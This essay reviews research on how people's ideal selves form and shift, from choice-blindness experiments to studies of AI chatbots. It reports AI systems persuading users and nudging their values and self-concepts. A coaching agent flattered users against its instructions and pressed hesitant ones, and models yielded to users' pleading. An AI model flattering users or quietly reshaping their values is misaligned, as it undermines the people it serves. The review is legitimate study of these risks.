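People who learn their ideals from others can still differ. Siblings with the same parents and school can hope for quite different things, and the Kyoto students' ideals did not exactly match what they thought Japan rewarded. The better tests of an ideal are whether it lasts and whether the person still wants it after learning how she came by it. A girl in Northern Ireland might find out that her classmates rarely imagine careers, think about it, and still hope above all to raise children. Her assistant would then have good reason to take that hope seriously. If she had never considered a career because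 she had never met a woman with one, the assistant would have reason to tell her about some women's careers before helping her plan. It is harder to say whether a person can make an ideal her own when she had few alternatives.

Knowing where ideals come from helps predict how a new influence could change them. A school programme changed what pupils thought they could become, and European Americans' wish for calm seems to have grown over twenty years. An assistant that millions of people consult every day could have a similar effect if it consistently praised one way of living. It might also make countries more alike. If it encouraged South Koreans and Japanese equally to seek excitement, the large difference between them could shrink, even if nobody intended to change either group.

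A shift like that would be very hard to see in any one person. If a user's wish for calm rose as fast as European Americans' did, their rating would change by less than a tenth of a point in ten years, much less than it ordinarily varies between two sittings of a questionnaire. Measuring rank-order stability wouldn't detect the shift either if everybody's ideals moved together. Asking Marta's friends whether she had changed would be little use if they had changed in the same direction.

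Researchers would have to compare the average ideals of people who use such assistants with those of similar people who don't, or with records from before the assistants spread. Tsai's surveys of the feelings people want could provide one such record, since most of the answers predate the common use of conversational AI.

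## Whether people can be led to hold a different ideal without noticing

European Americans' wish for calm grew over about twenty years without anyone trying to change it. Psychologists have tried to change what people want, usually in less than an hour. In some experiments they rewarded people for preferring a particular trait. In others they secretly altered people's answers and asked them to explain the altered versions.

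The experiments that came closest to testing ideal selves changed what people wanted in an ideal partner or how they ranked general values such as freedom. Others changed people's moral and political opinions or how they rated their actual selves.

### Learning to want an invented trait

Da Silva Frost (2024), in *Bias in Evaluations in Intergroup and Interpersonal Contexts*, gave people an ideal for "Reditry", a trait they had never heard of. The 403 participants were all in relationships and mainly attracted to men. In an online game, they met 24 men at a party and chose which ones to date. They saw each man's photograph and his scores for sense of humour and Reditry. A good date earned ten points and a bad one lost ten, and participants also found out how the dates they turned down would have gone.

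Reditry was really a measure of how babyish the man's face looked. For about half the participants it was a strong sign of a good date, with an average score of 90 for good dates and 48 for bad ones. For the rest it was a weaker sign, with averages of 81 and 58. The table shows the average answers after the game.

| | Strong sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted Reditry in an ideal partner (1 to 9) | 6.44 | 5.71 |
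| Thought their own partner had it (1 to 12) | 8.73 | 8.05 |
| Would be interested in a dating site for people high in it (1 to 9) | 6.13 | 5.46 |
| Wanted a sense of humour in an ideal partner (1 to 9) | 8.03 | 8.08 |

The three differences for Reditry are statistically significant but modest. If ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, a randomly chosen person from the first group would want Reditry more than a randomly chosen person from the second about 61% of the time. The groups did not differ on humour, which was equally useful to both, so the game seems to have changed the particular ideal it rewarded.

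Creating an ideal for an unknown trait is probably easier than replacing one someone has held for years. The experiment also doesn't show that people failed to notice what was happening. They knew they had to work out which guests would make good dates, and they saw each man's Reditry score before deciding, so many of them may have known why they had come to like Reditry. They rated their ideals straight after the game and may have lost interest in the trait by the next day.

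*Experimental Tests of the Role of Ideal Partner Preferences in Relationships* (Da Silva Frost and Eastwick, 2025) reports two larger experiments, one with 1,639 people that used the invented word and one with 2,027 that called the trait "youthfulness". According to *Scientists rewired people's romantic "type" using a made-up trait* (Dolan, 2025), people who had learned to value the trait thought, as before, that their partners had more of it, and they also tended to see more of it in themselves. They were also more likely to take "youthful" to mean energetic and less likely to take it to mean childish.

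That last result matters for anyone who records stated ideals, because an ideal might change while its wording stays the same. Nadia could say in both January and June that she hopes to be firm with her staff. In January she might mean applying the same rules to everyone, and in June being willing to shout.

People's ideals can also change for reasons they could explain and defend. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* reports an experiment in which how much people wanted a partner with money depended on income and on economic inequality between men and women. How much they wanted an attractive partner hardly changed. A person who wants a richer partner after losing her job may be responding to her new circumstances rather than being manipulated.

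### Confronting people with their own values

The psychologist Milton Rokeach used a more open method, which he called value self-confrontation. In his experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s, students ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by importance as guiding principles. Rokeach then showed some of them the average ranking from earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He commented that those students apparently cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them how supporters and opponents of civil rights had ranked the two values. The students compared these rankings with their own and said how satisfied they were with what they had written. A control group ranked the values but did not see the comparisons.

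Students who saw the comparisons later ranked equality higher, and the change was still there 15 to 17 months afterwards. They were also more likely than the control group to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

Rokeach's experiments are the best evidence that one short session can change people's standards for more than a year. But they targeted freedom and equality, and wanting equality is mostly a wish about society, not about oneself. Rokeach's second list of values, which included traits such as being honest, ambitious or forgiving, would have been closer to an ideal self.

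Critics objected that Rokeach's comments made it obvious which answer he admired. Students may have moved equality up the list to look better, and remembered to do the same at each retest. That explanation fits the replies to the NAACP less well, because they arrived outside the experiment. In a 1994 review, Joel Grube, Daniel Mayton and Sandra Ball-Rokeach found considerable evidence that self-confrontation changes values, but less evidence about why. Ball-Rokeach had worked with Rokeach on the method, so the review was not fully independent.

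Rokeach believed people changed because they were dissatisfied with themselves. If he was right, his method resembles what iSAGE would do by showing Alex that career had overtaken family in her priorities. Rokeach's students could see the information that influenced them and could have rejected it, although they probably didn't realise he was trying to change their values.

### Defending an answer one never gave

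In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has changed their earlier answer, and often defend the changed version. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

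People may not keep track of something as trivial as which stranger's face they preferred, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree) on a two-page questionnaire attached to a clipboard.

1. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. One version of the slip carried the statement that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden.
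2. The participant rated the statements and folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page.
3. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard pulled the slip off. The page underneath had the same layout, but it said that surveillance ought to be permitted.
4. The participant turned back to the first page. The experimenter asked him to read some of the statements aloud and explain his ratings, which now meant the opposite of what he had intended.

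Each participant faced two reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with extreme opinions noticed more often, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

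Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick soon afterwards, so they could not find out whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, first with 140 people and then with 232. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Sweden's schools to national control. The tablet then moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. The experimenter asked half the participants to read out the answers on the screen, and the other half to explain them as well. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. Participants rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later.

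Participants corrected about half of the altered answers in both experiments (48% and 50%). The table shows how far opinions then moved towards the false answer, in points on a 100-point scale. Its figures are sums of estimates from the researchers' combined analysis.

| What the participant did with the altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| Accepted it and read it out | 20 | 11 |
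| Accepted it and argued for it | 30 | 20 |

Someone who first marked 75, then accepted and defended an answer on the other side of the midpoint, would on average mark about 45 a few minutes later and 55 the next week. After a week, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

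The table may overstate the effect of the trick, because participants who accepted an altered answer had been less sure of their opinions than those who corrected it. It is safer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the tablet chose at random which to alter. The difference was 12 or 13 points within the session and about 5 to 7 points a week later. This is still a substantial change for an opinion nobody had argued against.

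The effect of arguing is also less certain than it looks. People who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the false ones, so the ones they accepted may have been about the issues that mattered least to them. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who spent longer explaining it did not change their opinions noticeably more, perhaps because giving any reason is enough.

People often discuss their political opinions with others and hear the opposing case, but they do this less often with their ideal selves. They may find it easier to argue for nationalised schools than for becoming someone they never wanted to be. But if an assistant recorded its user's ideal wrongly, read it back to her and asked why it mattered, it would accidentally repeat the Swedish procedure.

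### Flattering and unflattering changes

People might pay closer attention when the altered answer is about themselves. Ambrus (2023) tested this in *Flexibility is the Key to Stability* with 535 people in the UK. Participants used a 100-point slider to compare themselves with others on eight traits, such as honest, hard-working, dishonest and lazy. The computer later showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved by 20 points. They were asked to think for at least 20 seconds about times when they had shown each trait, and could then revise their ratings.

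Only 13 people reported that the ratings they saw differed from the ones they had given. On average, people kept 13.8 of the 20 points when the change was flattering and 10.5 when it was unflattering. The difference was larger among people whose altered ratings had started near the middle of the scale, where the computer chose the direction of the change at random. They kept 13.9 points of a flattering change and 8.5 of an unflattering one.

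These figures may reflect the use of a slider as much as people's views of themselves. The slider started from the false position, so a participant who didn't bother to move it kept all 20 points, whereas Strandberg's participants had to mark a fresh line on paper. Ambrus also found no effect on self-esteem or on how good, happy and capable people said they were, and she did not retest anyone.

In earlier experiments in the thesis, Ambrus used anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. Flattering anchors moved people's ratings of their own qualities more readily than unflattering ones did. In one experiment, people who had seen flattering anchors then gave nearly 15% more in a game where they divided money with someone else. This suggests that anchors can influence behaviour as well as self-ratings, at least for a few minutes.

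All of this concerns the actual self, so a flattering alteration could narrow the gap between a person and her ideal without changing the ideal. In *The Moral Self-Image Scale*, Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel (2015) used false feedback to change how caring, fair or honest people felt compared with the person they wanted to be. Their scale measures only that gap, so it can't show whether anyone's ideal changed.

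It is hard to predict from Ambrus's results which changes to an ideal people would accept, because both raising and lowering an ideal could count as flattering. Raising a woman's ideal patience from 80 to 100 makes her sound more admirable but leaves her further from her goal, while lowering it to 60 is less admirable but more comfortable.

### An election in Argentina

A large study from Argentina suggests that some commitments survive even when people accept false answers as their own. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested whether the method could change votes, as an earlier Swedish study had found. Shortly before the 2015 presidential election, 3,106 people completed an online survey on 12 political statements. For most participants, the website moved two answers to the other side of the scale. At the end,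 it told everyone that an algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not plan to vote for.

Participants let 55% of the altered answers stand, much as the Swedes had. But only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers the website had not changed. The difference was not statistically significant, and with groups of this size the true effect was probably below about three percentage points. In a smaller face-to-face version with 56 people, nobody who had named a candidate switched. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party, and others said the questions did not cover what they cared about.

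Rieznik and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer on the screen. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people let stand, and 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. The researchers take this as a sign that people can unconsciously detect a false answer. A simpler possibility is that some participants noticed something odd but didn't bother to say they wanted to change the answer. The study measured detection by whether they said this.

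The Argentine experiment was also a weaker test in one respect. The website always moved answers to 40 or 60, just past the midpoint, while the Swedish tablet moved them to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Someone who learns that she leans only slightly towards a policy she opposed has little reason to change her vote.

Even so, the result fits the view that some ideals are deeply held. The election was highly polarised, and many people had placed themselves near one end or the other of the scale between the two candidates. They could accept an out-of-character answer about one policy without reconsidering which side they were on. Similarly, a man who has wanted to be a good father since his son was born might accept a false record that he ranks patience below ambition and still want to be a good father just as much.

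### Mistakes and changes of mind

Many psychologists and philosophers take choice blindness to show that people don't know their own minds. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, doubt that it always does. They imagine Helena, who buys a blue dress because it is brighter, but the shop assistant packs a grey one by mistake. At home Helena finds the grey dress, believes she chose it and tells her flatmate she picked it because it was more elegant.

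On one interpretation, Helena still prefers the blue dress and is wrong about her own preference. On the other, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour in at least some cases, she now prefers the grey dress and is mistaken only in thinking that she wanted it all along. They credit the philosopher Dominic Lopes with a similar reading of the experiment with faces, on which people came to prefer a face because they believed they had chosen it.

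Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett give two main reasons for this view. The first is that people who sincerely state a preference and give good reasons for it deserve to be believed unless there is evidence against them. Having said something different a few minutes earlier is weak evidence. The second is that people tend to act on the new preference. When researchers later showed participants the same pairs of faces, they tended to choose the face they had defended by mistake.

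If Helena went back to the shop and saw the two dresses side by side, she should choose the blue one if she had only been mistaken, or the grey one if she had changed her mind. In Strandberg's results, roughly half to two-thirds of the shift in the accepted answers remained when participants rated the proposals afresh a week later, so some of them may have changed their minds while others had only made a mistake. New preferences between faces seem to have been more fragile. Taya, Gupta and colleagues studied these in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), and Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect had gone after a week.

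A lasting shift needn't be a change of mind, though, since participants may have remembered defending the false answer and repeated it to be consistent. The evidence about memory is mixed. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) found that most people could still give a rating consistent with their original one after seeing a false version, whether or not they had noticed the change. But when people in the *Self-delivered misinformation* experiment had accepted an altered answer, 68% of their later answers on a memory questionnaire had moved towards the altered version. Only 19% of their answers to unaltered questions had changed.

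Even without a trick, explaining a preference can change it. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a 1993 study in which Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft asked people to list reasons why their romantic relationships were going well or badly. Their attitudes then shifted, perhaps because they had concentrated on reasons that were easy to put into words. In a related study, people who had not analysed their reasons made better predictions about their relationships. This is a problem for Lang's co-reasoning, which depends on users explaining their ideals. A user might talk herself into an ideal that is easy to defend and drop one she felt strongly about but couldn't justify.

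Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett are more hopeful. They suggest that if giving reasons strengthens whichever preference a person defends, people can protect the commitments they care about most by explaining them to others before anyone misreports them. They also advise people to question claims about what they have chosen. Strandberg's results offer some support for this advice, since participants who corrected a false answer hardly changed their opinions.

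### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have secretly altered people's descriptions of their ideal selves and then followed those people for months. Rokeach followed people for over a year, but he used open persuasion and studied social values. Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers, but the answers were about political opinions and the follow-up lasted only a week. These results make it reasonable to expect that a vague or recent ideal could change in the same way. They don't justify assuming that someone could reverse a hope another person has held for twenty years, or that such a change would last.

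It might be harder to change which qualities people want in themselves than to change their opinions, but easier to change how they rank those qualities. Most people want nearly every good quality to some degree, as Fairchild's students did. A woman who reads that she hopes to become impatient will probably notice the mistake. But she may well not notice if someone moves ambition ahead of patience, because both qualities would still sound like her. An assistant that had to choose between them on her behalf would now choose differently.

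An experiment could test this by asking people to name and rank six attributes of their ideal selves, then secretly swapping the second and fifth for half of them. Some participants would only confirm the list, while others would explain the order. Everyone would write a new list from memory after a week, three months and a year. Comparing people whose lists were altered with those whose lists were not would separate the effect of the swap from ordinary changes in people's ideals over the year. The researchers would also have to justify leaving participants with a false belief about their own hopes for so long, since someone might turn down a job or end a relationship because of it.

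## What is known about AI systems changing what users aspire to

No published experiment seems to have recorded people's ideal selves, had them use an AI system for a while, and recorded their ideals again months later. Researchers have shown that a chatbot can change someone's opinion in one conversation, and that some of these changes last for weeks. They have also found small shifts in people's values, self-descriptions and commitment to a career. None of this shows that AI changes who people want to be, although the career research comes fairly close.

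### Changing an opinion

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK talk with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They picked a side at random and told the model to argue for it. Afterwards, people's answers had moved about 0.2 points towards the model's side on a five-point scale.

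People found an assistant more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more after talking with one that disagreed. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again. That shift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. Even so, people who call an assistant persuasive may only mean that they agree with it. If ideals work the same way, Nadia would trust an assistant more if it admired firmness as she does, but one that admired gentleness would be more likely to change her ideal.

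AI systems seem to be more persuasive when they have information about the user. Eder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic demographic facts about them, the odds that they would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than with a human opponent. A personal adviser of the kind Lang proposes would have far more information about its user.

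An AI system can also influence people without arguing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews research in which people wrote about a debated subject with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The writers later reported attitudes that leaned the same way. Most of them didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't prevent it.

People may even borrow an AI system's words for their own feelings. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, mention a study of DiaryMate, a diary-writing tool whose users adopted the model's way of describing emotions in place of their own. An assistant that drafted its user's answer to "Who would you like to be?" might have a similar effect.

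Nepal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The man who keeps insulting his brother could easily get such answers. He might still hope to become patient while growing more certain that his brother deserves the insults.

### How long the changes last

In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about a fifth on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks. Neutral chats did not change them, although people found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

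Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when the AI system isn't trying to change anything in particular, as it was in both of these experiments. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, one of which was whether to take a better-paid job in another city if it meant leaving one that the person and their partner liked. After each dilemma, participants completed a values questionnaire that describes people who care about various things and asks how similar the respondent is to them.

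Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Compared with the readers, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from greater weight on values such as achievement and power, while concern for other people hardly fell. Those who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers, so the extra thinking may explain some of the effect.

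By the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the people who had chatted and those who had read was gone. The chatters had moved part of the way back, and the readers had drifted in the direction the chatters first moved. With only 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect.

In Higgins's terms, the conversation probably made some values more accessible for a while without changing which values people held. But an assistant that asked Nadia about her ideals right after such a conversation could record the temporary shift and act on it for months.

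The three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction, which counts against Lang's suggestion that many separate advisers would be less dangerous than one. But neither participants' priorities nor the advice they wrote became detectably more alike.

People's reported values can stay changed for longer when someone deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. An AI system could deliver a similar exercise to people whether or not they asked for it.

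### Seeing oneself as more like the chatbot

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the actual self. They asked 92 Americans to rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100%, chat with GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes, and rate themselves again. Half talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

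People who had talked about personal topics then described themselves as slightly more like the chatbot. The average difference between their ratings and the chatbot's fell from 20.9 to 19.2 percentage points per trait. In the other group it fell by 0.8 points, which could have been chance. People who talked for longer tended to change more, though the correlation was weak (.25).

Of those who had discussed personal topics, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves, but hardly anyone would notice a shift of less than two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment also lacked a group who talked with a person or wrote about the same topics alone. GPT-4o probably rated itself favorably, so anyone who felt better about themselves after a pleasant chat would have moved closer to its ratings, whatever its personality.

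Li and colleagues regard the shifts as temporary but suspect such shifts could build up with repeated use. They did not retest anyone later. They also did not ask participants, before and after the chat, how they would ideally score on the 20 traits. Those questions would have added a few minutes to the survey and provided direct evidence about ideals.

Participants who had discussed personal topics also became slightly more alike. The average difference between two people's ratings fell from 26.6 to 25.3 points per trait.

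### Doubts about a career

The trial that comes closest to measuring people's aspirations concerned careers. Serena Soh and colleagues gave young adults a four-day programme of reflection on what they wanted to do. Some talked with a GPT-4o agent, and the others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national American sample, 224 of whom finished.

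Nepal, Soh and colleagues report that daily surveys showed benefits from both versions. But at the end of the larger trial, compared with people who had used the form, those who had talked with the agent identified slightly less with their commitments, had explored their options in less depth, and had more doubts about their careers. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

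These differences were small, with standardised coefficients between .04 and .08 at the end of the programme and .13 for the wider exploration a month later. Whether they are bad depends on the person. A student who is heading for law school because her parents expect it may benefit from some doubt, while another may give up a plan that would have suited her well. The trial measured how firmly people held their plans but not which plans they held, so someone could have become less sure about nursing without hoping to do something else instead.

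Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies. The agent was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise was not linked to how participants fared.

Pressure to decide was linked to doubt. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubt. People who were doubtful to begin with would also have hesitated more and been asked again more often, so the pressure may have been a result of doubt as well as a cause.

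If pressure does create doubt, Lang's adviser might weaken the ideal it is meant to confirm, because it keeps asking questions when a user can't explain why her ideal has changed. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting how often an agent asks for a decision and letting people decline to make one. An adviser that did this would sometimes have to leave its record of a user's ideals unsettled.

*Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a registered experiment on career preferences led from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, China, may provide more direct evidence. If it measures which careers people want before and after they use AI, it could show a change in what they hope for and not only in their confidence.

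### Help with goals people set for themselves

AI coaching can be useful without obviously changing what people want. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their background, priorities and what gave them energy. A third spent about 22 minutes discussing similar subjects with "Leon", an AI coach that ran on Claude.

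| | No support | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |

People who used the coach reported more progress than those with no support, by a third of a standard deviation. They did not do reliably better than people who answered the written questions. The coach made people feel more accountable for what they did next, which may explain some of their progress.

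The researchers also measured how far people pursued their goals because they cared about them rather than out of guilt or pressure, and found little difference between the three groups. So there is no sign that the coach talked people into goals that meant little to them, or that it helped them find goals that meant more.

The trial can't show whether the coach changed anyone's aims, because people set their goals only after the coaching. But the coaching may have broadened them. Although the task was to set career goals, 70 of the 107 people in the coached group set at least one goal outside their careers. Leon may have drawn out hopes they already had, or given them new ones by asking about their wider priorities. Those 70 people cared more about their goals than the other 37 did, which fits the first explanation slightly better.

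Other coaching studies have measured outcomes less closely related to ideals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 543 people set personal goals with one of five chatbots, and the researchers rated how specific the goals were. *Putting AI into career coaching* (2026) reports a trial with 82 people in which a coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings compared with a waiting list. A coach could help clients set specific goals and reduce their negative feelings whether or not it changed their ideals.

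A better test would record everyone's ideals first and then randomly assign people to coaches with different leanings, such as one that encourages ambition and one that encourages patience. If the two groups' ideals moved apart in the directions their coaches favoured, the coaches would almost certainly be the cause. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would be worth knowing about, and researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Schimpf and colleagues analysed only 323 of their original 517 participants, because the rest failed attention checks or did not return. With similar losses, the new experiment would need to start with about 630 people per group.

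### Machines that play a better self

Some systems show users an improved version of themselves. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built one for people learning English. The system clones the learner's voice from a short recording, and she then talks with an AI partner. When she says, "I want one hot latte... medium size", her twin rephrases this in her voice as "Can I have a medium hot latte?" The AI partner then answers the twin.

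The learner signed up because she wants to speak better English, so the general ideal is her own. The model supplies the words a more fluent version of her would use, and the developers decided how that version would sound. When they based an early version on a native speaker's voice, learners often found it "too fluent" to recognise as themselves. The final version kept the sound of the learner's voice but gave her a nearly standard English accent. A learner from Seoul might have hoped to speak fluently with a Korean accent, but the twin doesn't show her how that would sound.

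Park and colleagues had 20 Korean adults each try the twin and two alternatives. On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, the twin scored 4.83 and ordinary written corrections scored 4.03. But the same rephrasing in a stranger's voice scored 4.77, which was not reliably different from the twin's score. Participants seem to have liked the tactful rephrasing regardless of whose voice they heard. The study lasted about an hour and did not test whether the twin changed anyone's idea of the English speaker they hoped to become.

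Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues' 2024 chatbot, Future You, plays the user at age 60. Young adults tell it about their lives and goals, and it invents a life story that links their present age to 60. After a short conversation, users felt less anxious and more connected to their future selves. *Future You* (2025) compares text, voice and avatar versions of a self 30 years older. It mainly measures how similar, vivid and positive that future self seems, and also measures optimism and self-esteem.

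Here the user supplies the goals and the model fills in the rest of the imagined life. A man who says he hopes to teach might meet an older self who taught for thirty years, married happily and retired to a house by the sea, even though the man never mentioned the sea. If the conversation makes this future feel vivid and close, as its designers intend, he may come to want the house too. A higher score for connection to his future self would then partly reflect his attachment to something the model made up.

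*Letters from Future Self* (2025) compares AI with an older exercise in which people write to their future selves and then write the replies. Some young adults did this alone, while others received letters from an AI version of their future selves or chatted with it. AI made the exercise more engaging, especially through the letters, but the overall effect on career exploration was about the same with and without it. In interviews, people described writing alone as demanding but good for deep reflection. People who write the reply themselves must decide what kind of person their future self would be. AI lets them skip that step, which may be the most valuable part of the exercise.

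### Assistants that give way

An assistant could also stop supporting an ideal because its user argued against it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) studied how nine language models treated simulated users with randomly chosen ages, jobs and personalities. Another model judged the answers.

When the simulated users wanted personal advice, personal information about them made most of the models more soothing but also more likely to question how the users described the problem. The judge found the personalised answer more accepting of the user's description in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In debates, personal information instead made the models more open to the user's opinion.

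Kelley and Riedl also wrote 250 situations in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. This test used only one model, Qwen 3. One copy defended the goal but was allowed to reconsider, while another played the user and argued for the immediate preference over ten rounds. Giving the defender a profile of the user made no difference. But when the simulated user argued from personal experience, the odds that the defender would side with the immediate preference were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments.

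Real users may argue less persistently than a model instructed to keep going, but they do tend to explain themselves by talking about their lives. If Marta told her assistant about her bad nights and long days at work, it might stop encouraging her to exercise well before she stopped wanting to. The reassurance it gave her instead might then change her ideal.

### Ordinary conversations

Experiments can't show how often people in everyday life let an assistant decide what they value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

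In the study, about one conversation in 2,100 carried a severe risk of distorted value judgements, compared with about one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70. Rates were higher than most in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people are also most likely to talk about who they want to be.

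Even the low rates could involve many people. A service with ten million conversations a day would have nearly 4,800 severe value-judgement cases daily. But these are rates of risk, not harm, because the researchers mostly saw what people and Claude wrote, not what happened to people's values afterwards. Someone who asks Claude whether she is a good mother and accepts its answer may forget it within days.

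Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training a model on those ratings could encourage more such conversations.

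## When a changed ideal still counts as the person's own

Researchers need some idea of which changes are legitimate before they can say that a conversation has distorted someone's values. Influence alone doesn't make a change illegitimate, since people pick up ideals from teachers, novels and the people they marry, and most would be sorry to lose them all.

Ingrid, a hypothetical baker, starts using an AI assistant in January and tells it she hopes to become bolder and open a second shop. By September, she hopes to become calmer, keep her one shop and be home by four. In the months between, the assistant has done her accounts, responded to her late-night worries and discussed her plans with her almost every day. Her September answer would be the same whether she had learned something about herself or the assistant had talked her into settling for less.

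### Approval by the earlier self

In January, Ingrid thought bakers who stayed small were timid, so she would not have approved of her later, quieter ideal. If her January view decided whether that ideal was her own, the assistant would have to treat it as a corruption and keep sending her details of empty shops.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to discount that verdict. Paul writes that some experiences teach a person something "she could not have learned without having that kind of experience" (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Some also change her core preferences. Paul's main example, having a child, does both. If Ingrid had her first free month in fifteen years because her oven broke in May, then in January she was judging a life she had never tried.

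Some philosophers think people can know something about such experiences without having had them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that Elizabeth Harman thinks someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Amy Kind argues that these experiences are harder to imagine than others, but not impossible. If Harman and Kind are right, an assistant could have given the January Ingrid some idea of a quiet life, perhaps by telling her how other bakers found it. But Sarah Moss points out that statistics about other people are of limited use to those who might be exceptions. If half of all bakers who cut back are happier, Ingrid can't conclude that her own chance is 50% unless she can rule out belonging to some group with different odds.

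Asking permission along the way wouldn't help much either. The encyclopedia discusses Paul's example of love, which can transform people even though no single step does. A first coffee changes little, as does the dinner that follows, but after some decades the couple have become people they couldn't have imagined. Ingrid might likewise have agreed to every conversation with her assistant without ever agreeing to the overall change they produced.

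### Approval by the later self

In September, Ingrid says she is happier than she has been for years. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges. A nudge passes if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant facts and no irrational habits of thought.

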